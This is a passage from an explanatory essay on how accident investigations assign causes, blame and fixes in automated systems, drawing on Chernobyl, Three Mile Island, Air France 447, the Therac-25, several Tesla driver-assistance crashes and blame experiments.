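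Each method makes one change easier to see, but neither rules out the other. HFACS has a level for supervision, so a careful investigator could find the instruction and ask the company to withdraw it, and a CAST analyst could recommend the automatic shut-off. The better change depends on facts about the plant, such as how much time the operator has. An operator with a second gauge can deal with the problem in six minutes. If there are only ten seconds, only the automatic shut-off would help, but it would also interrupt 30 good deliveries a month unless the company repaired the switch first.

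### When everyone is a cause

Critics object that a method that finds causes at every level may leave nobody obliged to act. If a report lists the operator, supervisor, manufacturer, regulator and budget as causes, each party can blame the others. Reason had similar doubts about his own approach. In a 1999 chapter, *Are we casting the net too widely in our search for the factors contributing to errors and accidents?*, he pointed out that remote factors such as commercial pressure also exist in many organisations that have no accidents. They therefore explain little about why a particular accident happened, and the managers who receive the report can seldom change them.

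Leveson replies that CAST assigns specific duties to each controller. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) asks organisations to make someone responsible for carrying out each recommendation, to check that this was done, and to collect information on whether it worked. In the tank example, the maintenance manager would have a specific task and the power to do it.

This answers the charge that system methods excuse everyone, but only if someone with authority over all the controllers enforces the list. A plant's owner can enforce it, but the NTSB cannot. Reason's other complaint is harder to answer. CAST does not measure how much each factor contributed, so it gives little help in choosing changes to a reader who can afford only two of fifteen.

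### Two reports on Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained the Chernobyl accident twice. On 26 April 1986 the crew of the plant's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but the power had dropped sharply and they held it at about 200. At 1:23 a.m. they pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sends the control rods into the core. Within seconds the power surged and the reactor exploded.

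INSAG's first report, INSAG-1, published in September 1986, relied on the account Soviet experts had given at a meeting in Vienna the month before. It attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", combined with reactor features that made the effects of those errors worse. In July 1987 a Soviet court gave ten-year sentences to the plant's director, its chief engineer and the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test.

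By 1992, Soviet specialists had re-examined the accident and released much more about the reactor's design. INSAG's second report, INSAG-7, withdrew several of the accusations. The Soviet experts had said in Vienna that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. The crew had switched off a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. INSAG now accepted that the procedures allowed this and that doing so had not contributed to the accident.

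The shutdown rods were now a larger part of the explanation. Each had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons, with water beneath the graphite. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out this water, which had been absorbing some neutrons, so the reaction in the lower core could speed up for a few seconds. INSAG thought pressing the button may well have been the decisive contribution to the explosion. Engineers had seen the rods' effect during tests in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it, and the crew did not know about it. The reactor was also unstable at low power, because the reaction sped up as the cooling water turned to steam.

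In this report's terms, the crew had the authority to shut the reactor down, but the button did not give them control. They had withdrawn far more rods than the rules allowed, which made both problems worse, and INSAG-7 still described critical actions by the crew as ill judged. But the rules presented the minimum number of rods mainly as a way to control the power, so the crew could not have known that going below it might make the shutdown system dangerous.

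INSAG's second report explained the same events differently because INSAG had better evidence and looked beyond the rules the operators had broken. The emphasis shifted from making operators more disciplined to giving them a reactor they could safely stop. Soviet engineers had begun modifying the rods and making the remaining reactors of this type more stable soon after the accident, while the official explanation still emphasised the operators, so the revision did not prompt those repairs.

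### What the data settled in Katy, Texas

INSAG had to reconstruct the crew's actions from incomplete records. A modern car records its pedals, steering and speed, and these recordings can settle some disputes within days.

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told investigators that he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, and had passed out. Four days later Tesla published its own account, the local news site Covering Katy reported. *Man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's head of artificial intelligence, who wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and was still pressing it after the crash.

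The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), followed on 15 July. Data recovered from the car indicated that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car crashed at more than 70 mph. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction just before the house. So the driver was partly right that self-driving was on, but the software was not controlling the speed.

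The sheriff's investigators had also downloaded the car's data. According to the court documents described in *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (Carpenter and Shay, 2026), the car had been due to turn left, but the accelerator went down and the steering wheel turned right. Within six seconds the pedal was fully depressed and the car was doing 73 mph. Nobody touched the brake, and the investigators found no mechanical fault.

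None of this explains why the driver's foot was on the accelerator. He may have wanted to go faster. Police found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", and he had used the system for several deliveries that day without trouble. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Or he may have lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, as he said he did. Tests for a seizure, stroke or heart attack were negative, which makes a loss of consciousness less likely, but a simple faint can leave no trace. The pedal stayed down after the impact, which fits more than one of these explanations.

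The reason matters in court because prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, which in Texas requires recklessness, and a man who has fainted does not have what Rasmussen called "power of control". A safety investigation also considers the car's design. The data show that the car allowed full acceleration towards the end of a residential street, but not whether Tesla should have built it to resist this.

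The NTSB did not give a probable cause and said that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation. The NTSB took about two years to determine a probable cause for the Ford crashes. Some news coverage drew conclusions about blame before the NTSB had determined a cause. The headline of the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) turned a finding about a pedal into one about blame. The summary of The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* went further, claiming that the NTSB had said the driver "caused" the crash.

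After an earlier Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, the NTSB had warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause from a preliminary report (NTSB, 2021). Police first said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB eventually found that the driver had been in it, and attributed the crash to his speed and intoxication.

The Katy inquiries also overlap more than the principle of separation suggests. The sheriff's office that arrested the driver is a party to the NTSB's investigation. So is Tesla, and the victim's family is suing both Tesla and the driver. NHTSA opened its own investigation of the crash while already conducting another that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas.

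### Who holds the evidence

In Katy the police, the NTSB and Tesla all had the data, and the public learned the main facts within a month. Two other fatal crashes came to light differently. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, reported in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* that a Model 3 was standing still in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on 6 October 2025 when a truck hit it, killing the Model 3's driver. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes a similar crash on 31 October 2025 in Mesa, Arizona, where a pickup truck struck a Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway at about three in the morning. The Model 3's driver also died.

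Carmakers must report a crash to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. In 2026 Electrek used the place, time and car model to match both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed under this rule. Each report lists the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph. In the public versions, Tesla had blacked out the crash description, the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road, calling them confidential business information.

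Electrek suspects "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but acknowledges that the driver might instead have fallen ill while the system held the car in place. These explanations have opposite implications for who should have had authority. If the software stopped the car for no reason, the driver needed a faster way to overrule it, but if the driver was unconscious, the software needed a better way to get the car off the road. Tesla's records might show which explanation is right, but outsiders cannot check them.

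The redactions apply only to the public file, and NHTSA can read the full reports. The redactions also don't prove that Tesla refused to help the police, and Electrek was still asking the Florida patrol whether it had received the data. But people outside NHTSA cannot learn whether Tesla gave an explanation, or test it if it did.

Investigators can learn little from the word "engaged" without the rest of the record. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* describes another Tesla report that gives the same status, this time for a Model 3 that crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, killing its driver. The police had not mentioned driver assistance. The status alone doesn't show that the software chose that speed. The Katy driver had also engaged the system, and the accelerator data showed that he was controlling the speed.

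The NTSB could obtain more data than a journalist or a local police force. Its rules let it subpoena a company's data. It can also publish confidential commercial information when that is necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or a probable cause, if it gives the company at least ten days' notice. But it investigates few road crashes. In the others, families may have to sue to obtain the data, and even then they depend on the manufacturer to produce it. The lawyer for the Katy victim's family told Hutchinson that Teslas send a "collision snapshot" to the company's servers. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla said it could not find that data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs then hired an expert, who recovered it from the car's computer.

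## Does blame go to whoever had control?

The public may blame someone long before investigators report, often the person who was nearest the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this person may have had little control over what happened. She compares the operator of a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from its designers and managers. Her two main examples are a nuclear accident and an air crash.

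### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let out excess pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out.

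The operators did not know this. A light on their panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so they inferred it from the level in a connected tank, which stayed full. With alarms going off, they concluded that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

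These operators had the authority and enough control to override the pumps, though Elish counts them among those with limited control. They lacked the information to see that they shouldn't override them.

That October, a presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, but for human failures. The commission explained that these included failures by the organisations that built, ran and regulated the plant, as well as by the operators. A relief valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but nobody had clearly warned the Three Mile Island crew about it.

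Newspapers had by then concluded that the operators were mainly to blame. Two weeks after the accident, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its findings, an Associated Press story opened with the operators and left the poor design of control rooms to the end. It later emerged that managers had kept the plant running through weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. In a 1999 documentary, a journalist still said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. He was probably right, but the accident would also have been minor if the panel had shown that the valve was open.

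### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected and the software stopped enforcing its hard limit against stalling, so the pilots had more control when they no longer knew how fast they were flying. One of them pulled the stick back. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A little over four minutes after the tubes froze, it hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

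A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, and for more than a minute the aircraft had ample height for that. But the cues in the cockpit were confusing. The wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computers rejected the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning, which made the correction look like a mistake. The two pilots' sticks also moved independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The two junior pilots had flown mainly Airbuses, in which they spent more time monitoring than flying, so they were much like the out-of-practice operators Bainbridge had described.

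The French investigation agency, the BEA, issued its final report in 2012. It found that the ice had started the sequence and the crew's responses had led to the crash, and listed weaknesses in training and in the information the cockpit gave the pilots. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN's story repeated the BEA's phrase "total loss of cognitive control". It mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these tubes could ice up and that their replacement had begun, though not yet on this aircraft.

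This case supports Elish less than Three Mile Island does. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and kept flying safely, so pilots could survive the failure in a similar cockpit. The Air France pilots had authority throughout and had control for at least the first minute. They lacked the ability to use it, partly because of their training and the automation they were used to. The news coverage was one-sided, but it was fair to assign the crew some of the blame.

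Operators sometimes escape blame altogether. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. If she is right, operators are most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after a well-publicised accident. Her three hand-picked accidents cannot show how common the pattern is, and she concentrates on American perceptions.

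### Pilots in court

Elish and Tim Hwang had already studied the legal side in a 2015 history of twentieth-century autopilot litigation. Under US regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft and has final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. After an Army aircraft on autopilot collided with a small private plane, a federal court held in *Brouse v. United States* (1949) that a crew using "robot control" still had to keep a constant lookout. Autopilots now do far more of the flying, but the pilot's legal position has barely changed.

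Certification has a similar effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, no certified part has failed, so the only fault left to find is the pilot's. But airline pilots seldom pay the damages themselves, because employers normally pay for their employees' negligence. Most people driving their own cars have no employer to pay for them, although an insurer may.

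### Calculating the operator's share

Elish judges how much control an operator had by reading accounts of the accident. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to calculate it. They ask how well someone who knew everything the automation had sensed, worked out and chosen could predict the final action. Any uncertainty that remains must come from the human:

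responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system takes, and Y is everything the automation contributed. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known.

Suppose a camera on a packing line flags half of the packages as faulty, and an inspector decides which to discard. She agrees with the camera nine times out of ten, whichever way it judges. Overall she discards half the packages, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the camera's judgement:

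H(Z | Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is therefore 47 per cent. It would fall to 8 per cent if she agreed with the camera 99 times out of 100, and to zero if she always agreed. If she ignored the camera, it would be 100 per cent.

An inspector who ignored the camera and tossed a coin would also score 100 per cent, although her decisions would be worthless. An inspector who never looked at a package and always followed the camera would score zero, the same as one who had no chance to disagree. Douer and Meyer avoid this second problem by assuming a rational operator who knows how reliable the automation is, but the score then describes the job rather than the person doing it. The model also ignores time, so a veto that the operator has two seconds to use counts the same as one she has an hour to use.

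The score is an average over many future events, so it suits a designer better than a court. An older model that Douer and Meyer discuss applies to a single event. It gives each party a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action decided the outcome. If three managers unanimously approve a dangerous machine and two votes were enough, one other vote would have to change before any manager's vote was decisive, so each scores 1/2. But if either the driver or the car could have prevented a crash by braking, each scores a full 1, so the model can treat both as responsible without dividing the fault between them.

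### An alarm at a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the newer measure to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor indicates that a tank is empty, the control room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty, and flushing the tank ruins the milk. Even so, 99.975 per cent of alerts are correct.

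Operators can also rely on memory, and they estimated that they would be right about a tank nine times out of ten. Suppose an alert arrives but the operator thinks the tank still holds milk. The sensor is so reliable that the chance the tank is empty is still 99.775 per cent. Climbing up to check takes 15 minutes and wastes about 750 shekels of production if the tank is empty, while flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels. On average, checking costs about 748 shekels and flushing about 11. A rational operator therefore always follows the alert, so the operator's share of responsibility is zero.

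The researchers then described an accident to five people at the factory, apparently one from each of five jobs. In the story, an operator obeys a false alert and the factory loses 2,000 litres of milk. The control room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held that person fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed.

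Five people can show only that such a gap exists, and the one who excused the operator did the same job. The supervisor also argued that the operator could have called to check, since in the story the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier. But by the study's figures, each minute of delay costs about 50 shekels, while obeying an alert without checking loses only about 1 shekel on average, so calling every time would cost far more than it saved. If anyone could have prevented the loss at a reasonable cost, it was more likely whoever chose the sensors.

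### Experiments on blame

Members of the public also tend to blame the person, but not in every situation. Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to read short stories about a car that kills a pedestrian (*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, 2018 preprint, published in a journal in 2020). In most of the stories, a main driver controls the car and a second driver monitors and can intervene. Either may be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers pooled the two ratings. The table shows average ratings from the first study, which had 786 participants.

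| What happened | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drove, human monitored, both failed to act | 73 | 57 |
| Human drove, machine monitored, both failed to act | 78 | 53 |
| Two machines shared the job, both failed to act | – | 68 |
| Only the monitoring driver erred, by swerving into the pedestrian | 87 | 84 |

People blamed a machine almost as much as a human when it alone made the mistake. They blamed the machine less only when a human had failed too. For the same failure, a machine received 68 points of blame alongside another machine but 53 to 57 alongside a person. A second study, with 779 participants, found a similar gap of 11 to 24 points. The gap disappeared in a third study, with 973 participants, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

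Unlike those stories, the five in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) varied how capable the human was of preventing the crash. The study had 250 participants, 50 for each story. In every story, the car drives well for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails and the car crashes. The driver is attentive in one story and distracted in the other four, where the distraction is either brief or longer, and either chosen (reading the news, for example) or caused by a wandering mind.

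On a 100-point scale, participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They rated a distracted driver's awareness 31 points lower and linked low awareness to a lower ability to take over. Yet the ability they attributed to the driver had no detectable effect on how much they blamed him. They also blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news. These judgments violate the ordering that Flemisch and colleagues proposed, in which responsibility should not exceed ability.

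The two experiments agree on who gets more of the blame but not on how much more. The stories may explain the difference, since the car in Beckers and colleagues' study signalled for help, whereas the machines in the other study failed to act. Awad and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people were harsher on machines. In one, people blamed a robot more than a human for the same decision, and in another they lost trust faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same error. Together, the results suggest that people are lenient towards machines when a human was also supposed to prevent the accident, but not in general. The participants in all these experiments were reading about imaginary events, and they may judge differently from jurors who have heard weeks of evidence.

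*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* offers a rough check from real crashes, using press reports from January 2015 to August 2025. The reports cited distracted driving in 28.7 per cent of crashes involving partly automated cars, compared with 9.8 per cent for other vehicles. These figures don't show whether drivers of partly automated cars are more distracted or reporters look harder for a human error when a machine was involved.

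### A Florida jury divides the fault

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami did not absolve the carmaker in a case where car and driver had both failed. Awad and colleagues had predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers in such cases.

The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

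McGee had a great deal of control. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that he had one hand on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he was the sole cause of the crash. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

The case against Tesla was about decisions it had made before the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work. The instructions restricted it to divided highways without crossing traffic, but the car did not enforce this. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. A driver who lost Autopilot for ignoring the warnings could get it back by putting the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had lost it for this reason 23 times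 in three months, including once on the drive that ended in the crash.

The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share came to about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages punish conduct, so Tesla's $243 million total is a poor measure of how the jury divided control. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

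Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. A Florida senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems had died in committee in March.

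Business groups also took Tesla's side. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) contends that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had faulted the Model S for lacking three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber warns that such braking would also make cars stop for hazards that aren't there. It argues that companies will offer fewer safety features if offering one exposes them to liability for not offering three more.

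The objection is fair for the braking but weaker for the block on unsuitable roads, because Tesla had already told drivers where not to use Autopilot and a block would have enforced those instructions.

One verdict doesn't refute the prediction about juries. The plaintiffs were bystanders who had no part in operating the car, and because punitive damages were at issue, the jury heard evidence about how Tesla had promoted Autopilot. In 2023, another jury cleared Tesla over a crash that killed a driver named Lee (Fortune, 2023). Tesla had argued that Lee had been drinking and that nothing showed he had switched Autopilot on.

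### Moving liability in advance

The Florida jury divided the fault six years after the crash. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle part of the question of fault before a crash happens. It lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives.

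The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They must still be fit to drive, insure the car and keep it roadworthy. The company can face fines or lose its authorisation, and it commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

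The Act follows the Flemisch ordering more closely than US practice does, because the user gives up much of the responsibility along with control. But it would not have helped McGee or the BlueCruise drivers, because Level 2 systems fall outside the scheme and the driver remains liable. The Act does make it an offence to market such a system in a way that could mislead people into thinking the car drives itself.

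Even in an authorised car, the user loses immunity and becomes responsible as a driver if the car issues a "transition demand" and the time allowed for taking over runs out. Someone who has legally been ignoring the road then has to understand the traffic and respond. If regulators allow too little time, the Act will recreate the handover problem it was meant to solve.

### Why keep a person answerable?

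Elish's idea of the crumple zone does not fit McGee well, because he was pressing the accelerator. Nor does it fit the drunk driver in the crash near Spring, Texas, or the driver in Katy, if he was conscious. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, and she doesn't propose a rule that always excuses the operator, which would fail in cases like these.

Holding people answerable can also prevent accidents. A driver who expects to answer for a crash has a reason to leave a dropped phone on the floor. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, and looking up takes a driver very little effort. Awad and colleagues suggest that if blame shifted to the machine, drivers might deliberately leave its mistakes uncorrected. They also mention a suspicion that some judges rely too heavily on risk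 scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, because they can blame the score if the defendant commits another crime.

This argument works best for deliberate choices, such as drinking before a drive or using Autopilot on a road that the manual rules out. It is weaker for mind-wandering, which nobody chooses, and it fails for a driver who has no time to react. McGee was legally responsible for the car throughout, and losing Autopilot 23 times had not changed his habits.

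Manufacturers respond to incentives as well. Before the 1960s, as Awad and colleagues point out, drivers took most of the blame for crashes, and US carmakers had little reason to make cars safer for occupants until the law required it. A court can assign fault to both the driver and the designer. McGee could have ignored his phone, but only Tesla could have made Autopilot stay off for longer after repeated warnings, a change that one of the plaintiffs' experts said would have prevented the crash.

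## Why do some fixes get made and others not?

An investigation can identify a change that would have prevented an accident, and the change may still never be made. Investigators may decide not to recommend it, and if they do recommend it, whoever has the power to make it may refuse, wait or do something cheaper. Weak fixes tend to get through this process more often than strong ones.

### Ranking fixes by strength

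Safety engineers rank fixes by how little they depend on people doing the right thing every time. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the shortest form of the ranking, which is to design the hazard out if possible, otherwise guard against it physically, and warn people only if neither can be done. Longer versions put software limits after physical guards, and procedures and training last. The table applies the ranking, strongest first, to the invented accident in which a solvent tank overflowed and caught fire.

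| Fix | At the tank | Operator's authority | Operator's workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Use a solvent that does not burn | Unchanged | Falls, because a spill matters less |
| Physical barrier | Fit a float that closes the valve mechanically | Falls, because nobody can fill past that level | Falls slightly |
| Software limit | Program the computer to close the valve when the top switch trips | Passes to the software, unless the operator can override it | Shifts from watching the tank to watching the software |
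| Warning | Install a clearer alarm | Unchanged | Rises, because each alarm needs a decision |
| Procedure | Require the operator to stop the delivery at every alarm | Narrows, because the rule replaces judgement | Rises |
| Training | Teach operators to recognise a stuck gauge | Unchanged | Rises, because they must remember and apply it |

Removing the hazard is often the most expensive fix and is sometimes impossible. A radiotherapy machine, for example, has to produce radiation. Training doesn't change the operator's authority or control, but it may increase her responsibility, because an error looks worse when she has been trained to avoid it.

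The ranking assumes that the fix addresses the right cause. A well-made barrier against the wrong danger protects nobody.

### Why investigators choose easy fixes

Sidney Dekker observed that the easier a recommendation is to carry out, the less it usually achieves. *Making Recommendations*, a chapter of his guide to human error, describes how three easy remedies fail. Reminders to be careful work only until the shock of the accident wears off. A new procedure eventually conflicts with the demands of the job or gets lost among other paperwork. Dismissing the person who made the error leaves the same problem for whoever comes next.

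Investigators have practical reasons for the remedies they recommend. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators from several industries in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which someone already had a practical remedy. This is an example of the stop rules that Rasmussen described.

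Ben Hutchinson, who summarised the paper for other safety practitioners, reports that the investigators believed they simply fixed what they found. Yet they also described running short of time and money, struggling to interview people outside their own company, and facing managers who disliked criticism. Some stopped once they had about five fixes, and others recommended changes the organisation was already considering. None blamed a poor investigation method, so a better one might not help much.

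Lundberg and colleagues accept that choosing a workable fix may be sensible. A recommendation that nobody can carry out doesn't prevent accidents. But if investigators record only the causes that someone can fix today, nobody builds up knowledge of the others.

### Evidence from hospitals

Many hospitals have to investigate serious incidents and file the results, so researchers can count what the investigators proposed. Kellogg and colleagues read 302 investigations from 2001 to 2008 at a 750-bed American teaching hospital. Nearly two-thirds proposed no changes, and the other 106 proposed 499. Training made up 20 per cent of these, changes to a process 19.6 per cent and reminders of an existing policy 15.2 per cent. Changes to the physical environment made up 4.8 per cent and changes to computer systems 4.6 per cent.

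In one case, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The investigating team concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed reminding staff of the policy at meetings. The hospital investigated 25 cases of objects left inside patients over the eight years, and new cases kept occurring. Kellogg and colleagues suspect that weak fixes were the reason. This is plausible, but the number of cases can't prove it, because a hospital that performs 35,000 operations a year might leave a few objects behind under any policy.

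*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations of very serious incidents in three Australian states. It rated their recommendations using criteria adapted from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) had used earlier. A strong recommendation depends little on changing what people do, a medium one revises policies or standardises practice, and a weak one relies on people to behave differently.

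Bowditch and colleagues rated 6 per cent of the recommendations strong, 51 per cent medium and 43 per cent weak. They report that earlier studies generally found 3 to 8 per cent to be strong. A review by Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, put the share below 7 per cent. Almost all the Australian teams said they had taken a systems approach, but 32 of the 300 investigations attributed the incident only to the people involved.

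One strong recommendation was to change an electronic record so that only fairly senior doctors could authorise new criteria for an emergency call. It counts as strong because the software enforces it, and it works by taking authority from junior staff.

England's national patient safety investigators, who follow the model of air accident investigation, did no better. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 recommendations that the investigators published in 2021 and 2022, and rated 36 weak, three intermediate and none strong.

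Strong fixes are rare in all of these studies, although the percentages from different countries are not strictly comparable. Bowditch and colleagues counted revising an existing policy as medium, while Peerally and colleagues counted writing a new one as weak. The grades are also predictions based on the type of fix, and the studies did not measure how many accidents each fix prevented.

### The Therac-25

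The Therac-25, which gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using a beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the X-ray equipment in place, the patient could receive many times the intended dose. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), came to rely on software to prevent this.

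The Therac-20, an earlier model than the Therac-25, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that could stop the beam whatever the computer did. AECL left out much of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied instead on software that one person had written. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. A physicist in Chicago later found one of the Therac-25's software errors in the Therac-20. When new students typed in unusual ways, the error made his machine blow fuses and shut down, but it never injured anyone.

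The Therac-25's operator sat outside a shielded room and depended on the console. It displayed messages such as "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. At one clinic the console displayed about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a minor fault the operator was allowed to continue by pressing P, for "proceed", up to five times, but she had no way of telling whether it was safe.

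In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received at least one dose of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a typical dose is about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire the beam without spreading it out, and the company's engineers said it could not. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the console displayed "no dose" and the operator pressed P four times. The patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

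AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned the mechanism and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. An engineering change like this ranks as a strong fix, but it probably addressed the wrong cause, since Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely. The next overdose, in Yakima, Washington, that December, left a patient with striped burns. The hospital's staff did not suspect the machine, partly because of AECL's claim.

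In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device, independent of the computer, to check the turntable's position. In November the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL for such an interlock. It also wanted dose-rate faults to shut the machine down fully, so that operators could not just press P to continue. AECL installed no interlock. It still let operators press P after a fault, but cut the limit from five presses to three.

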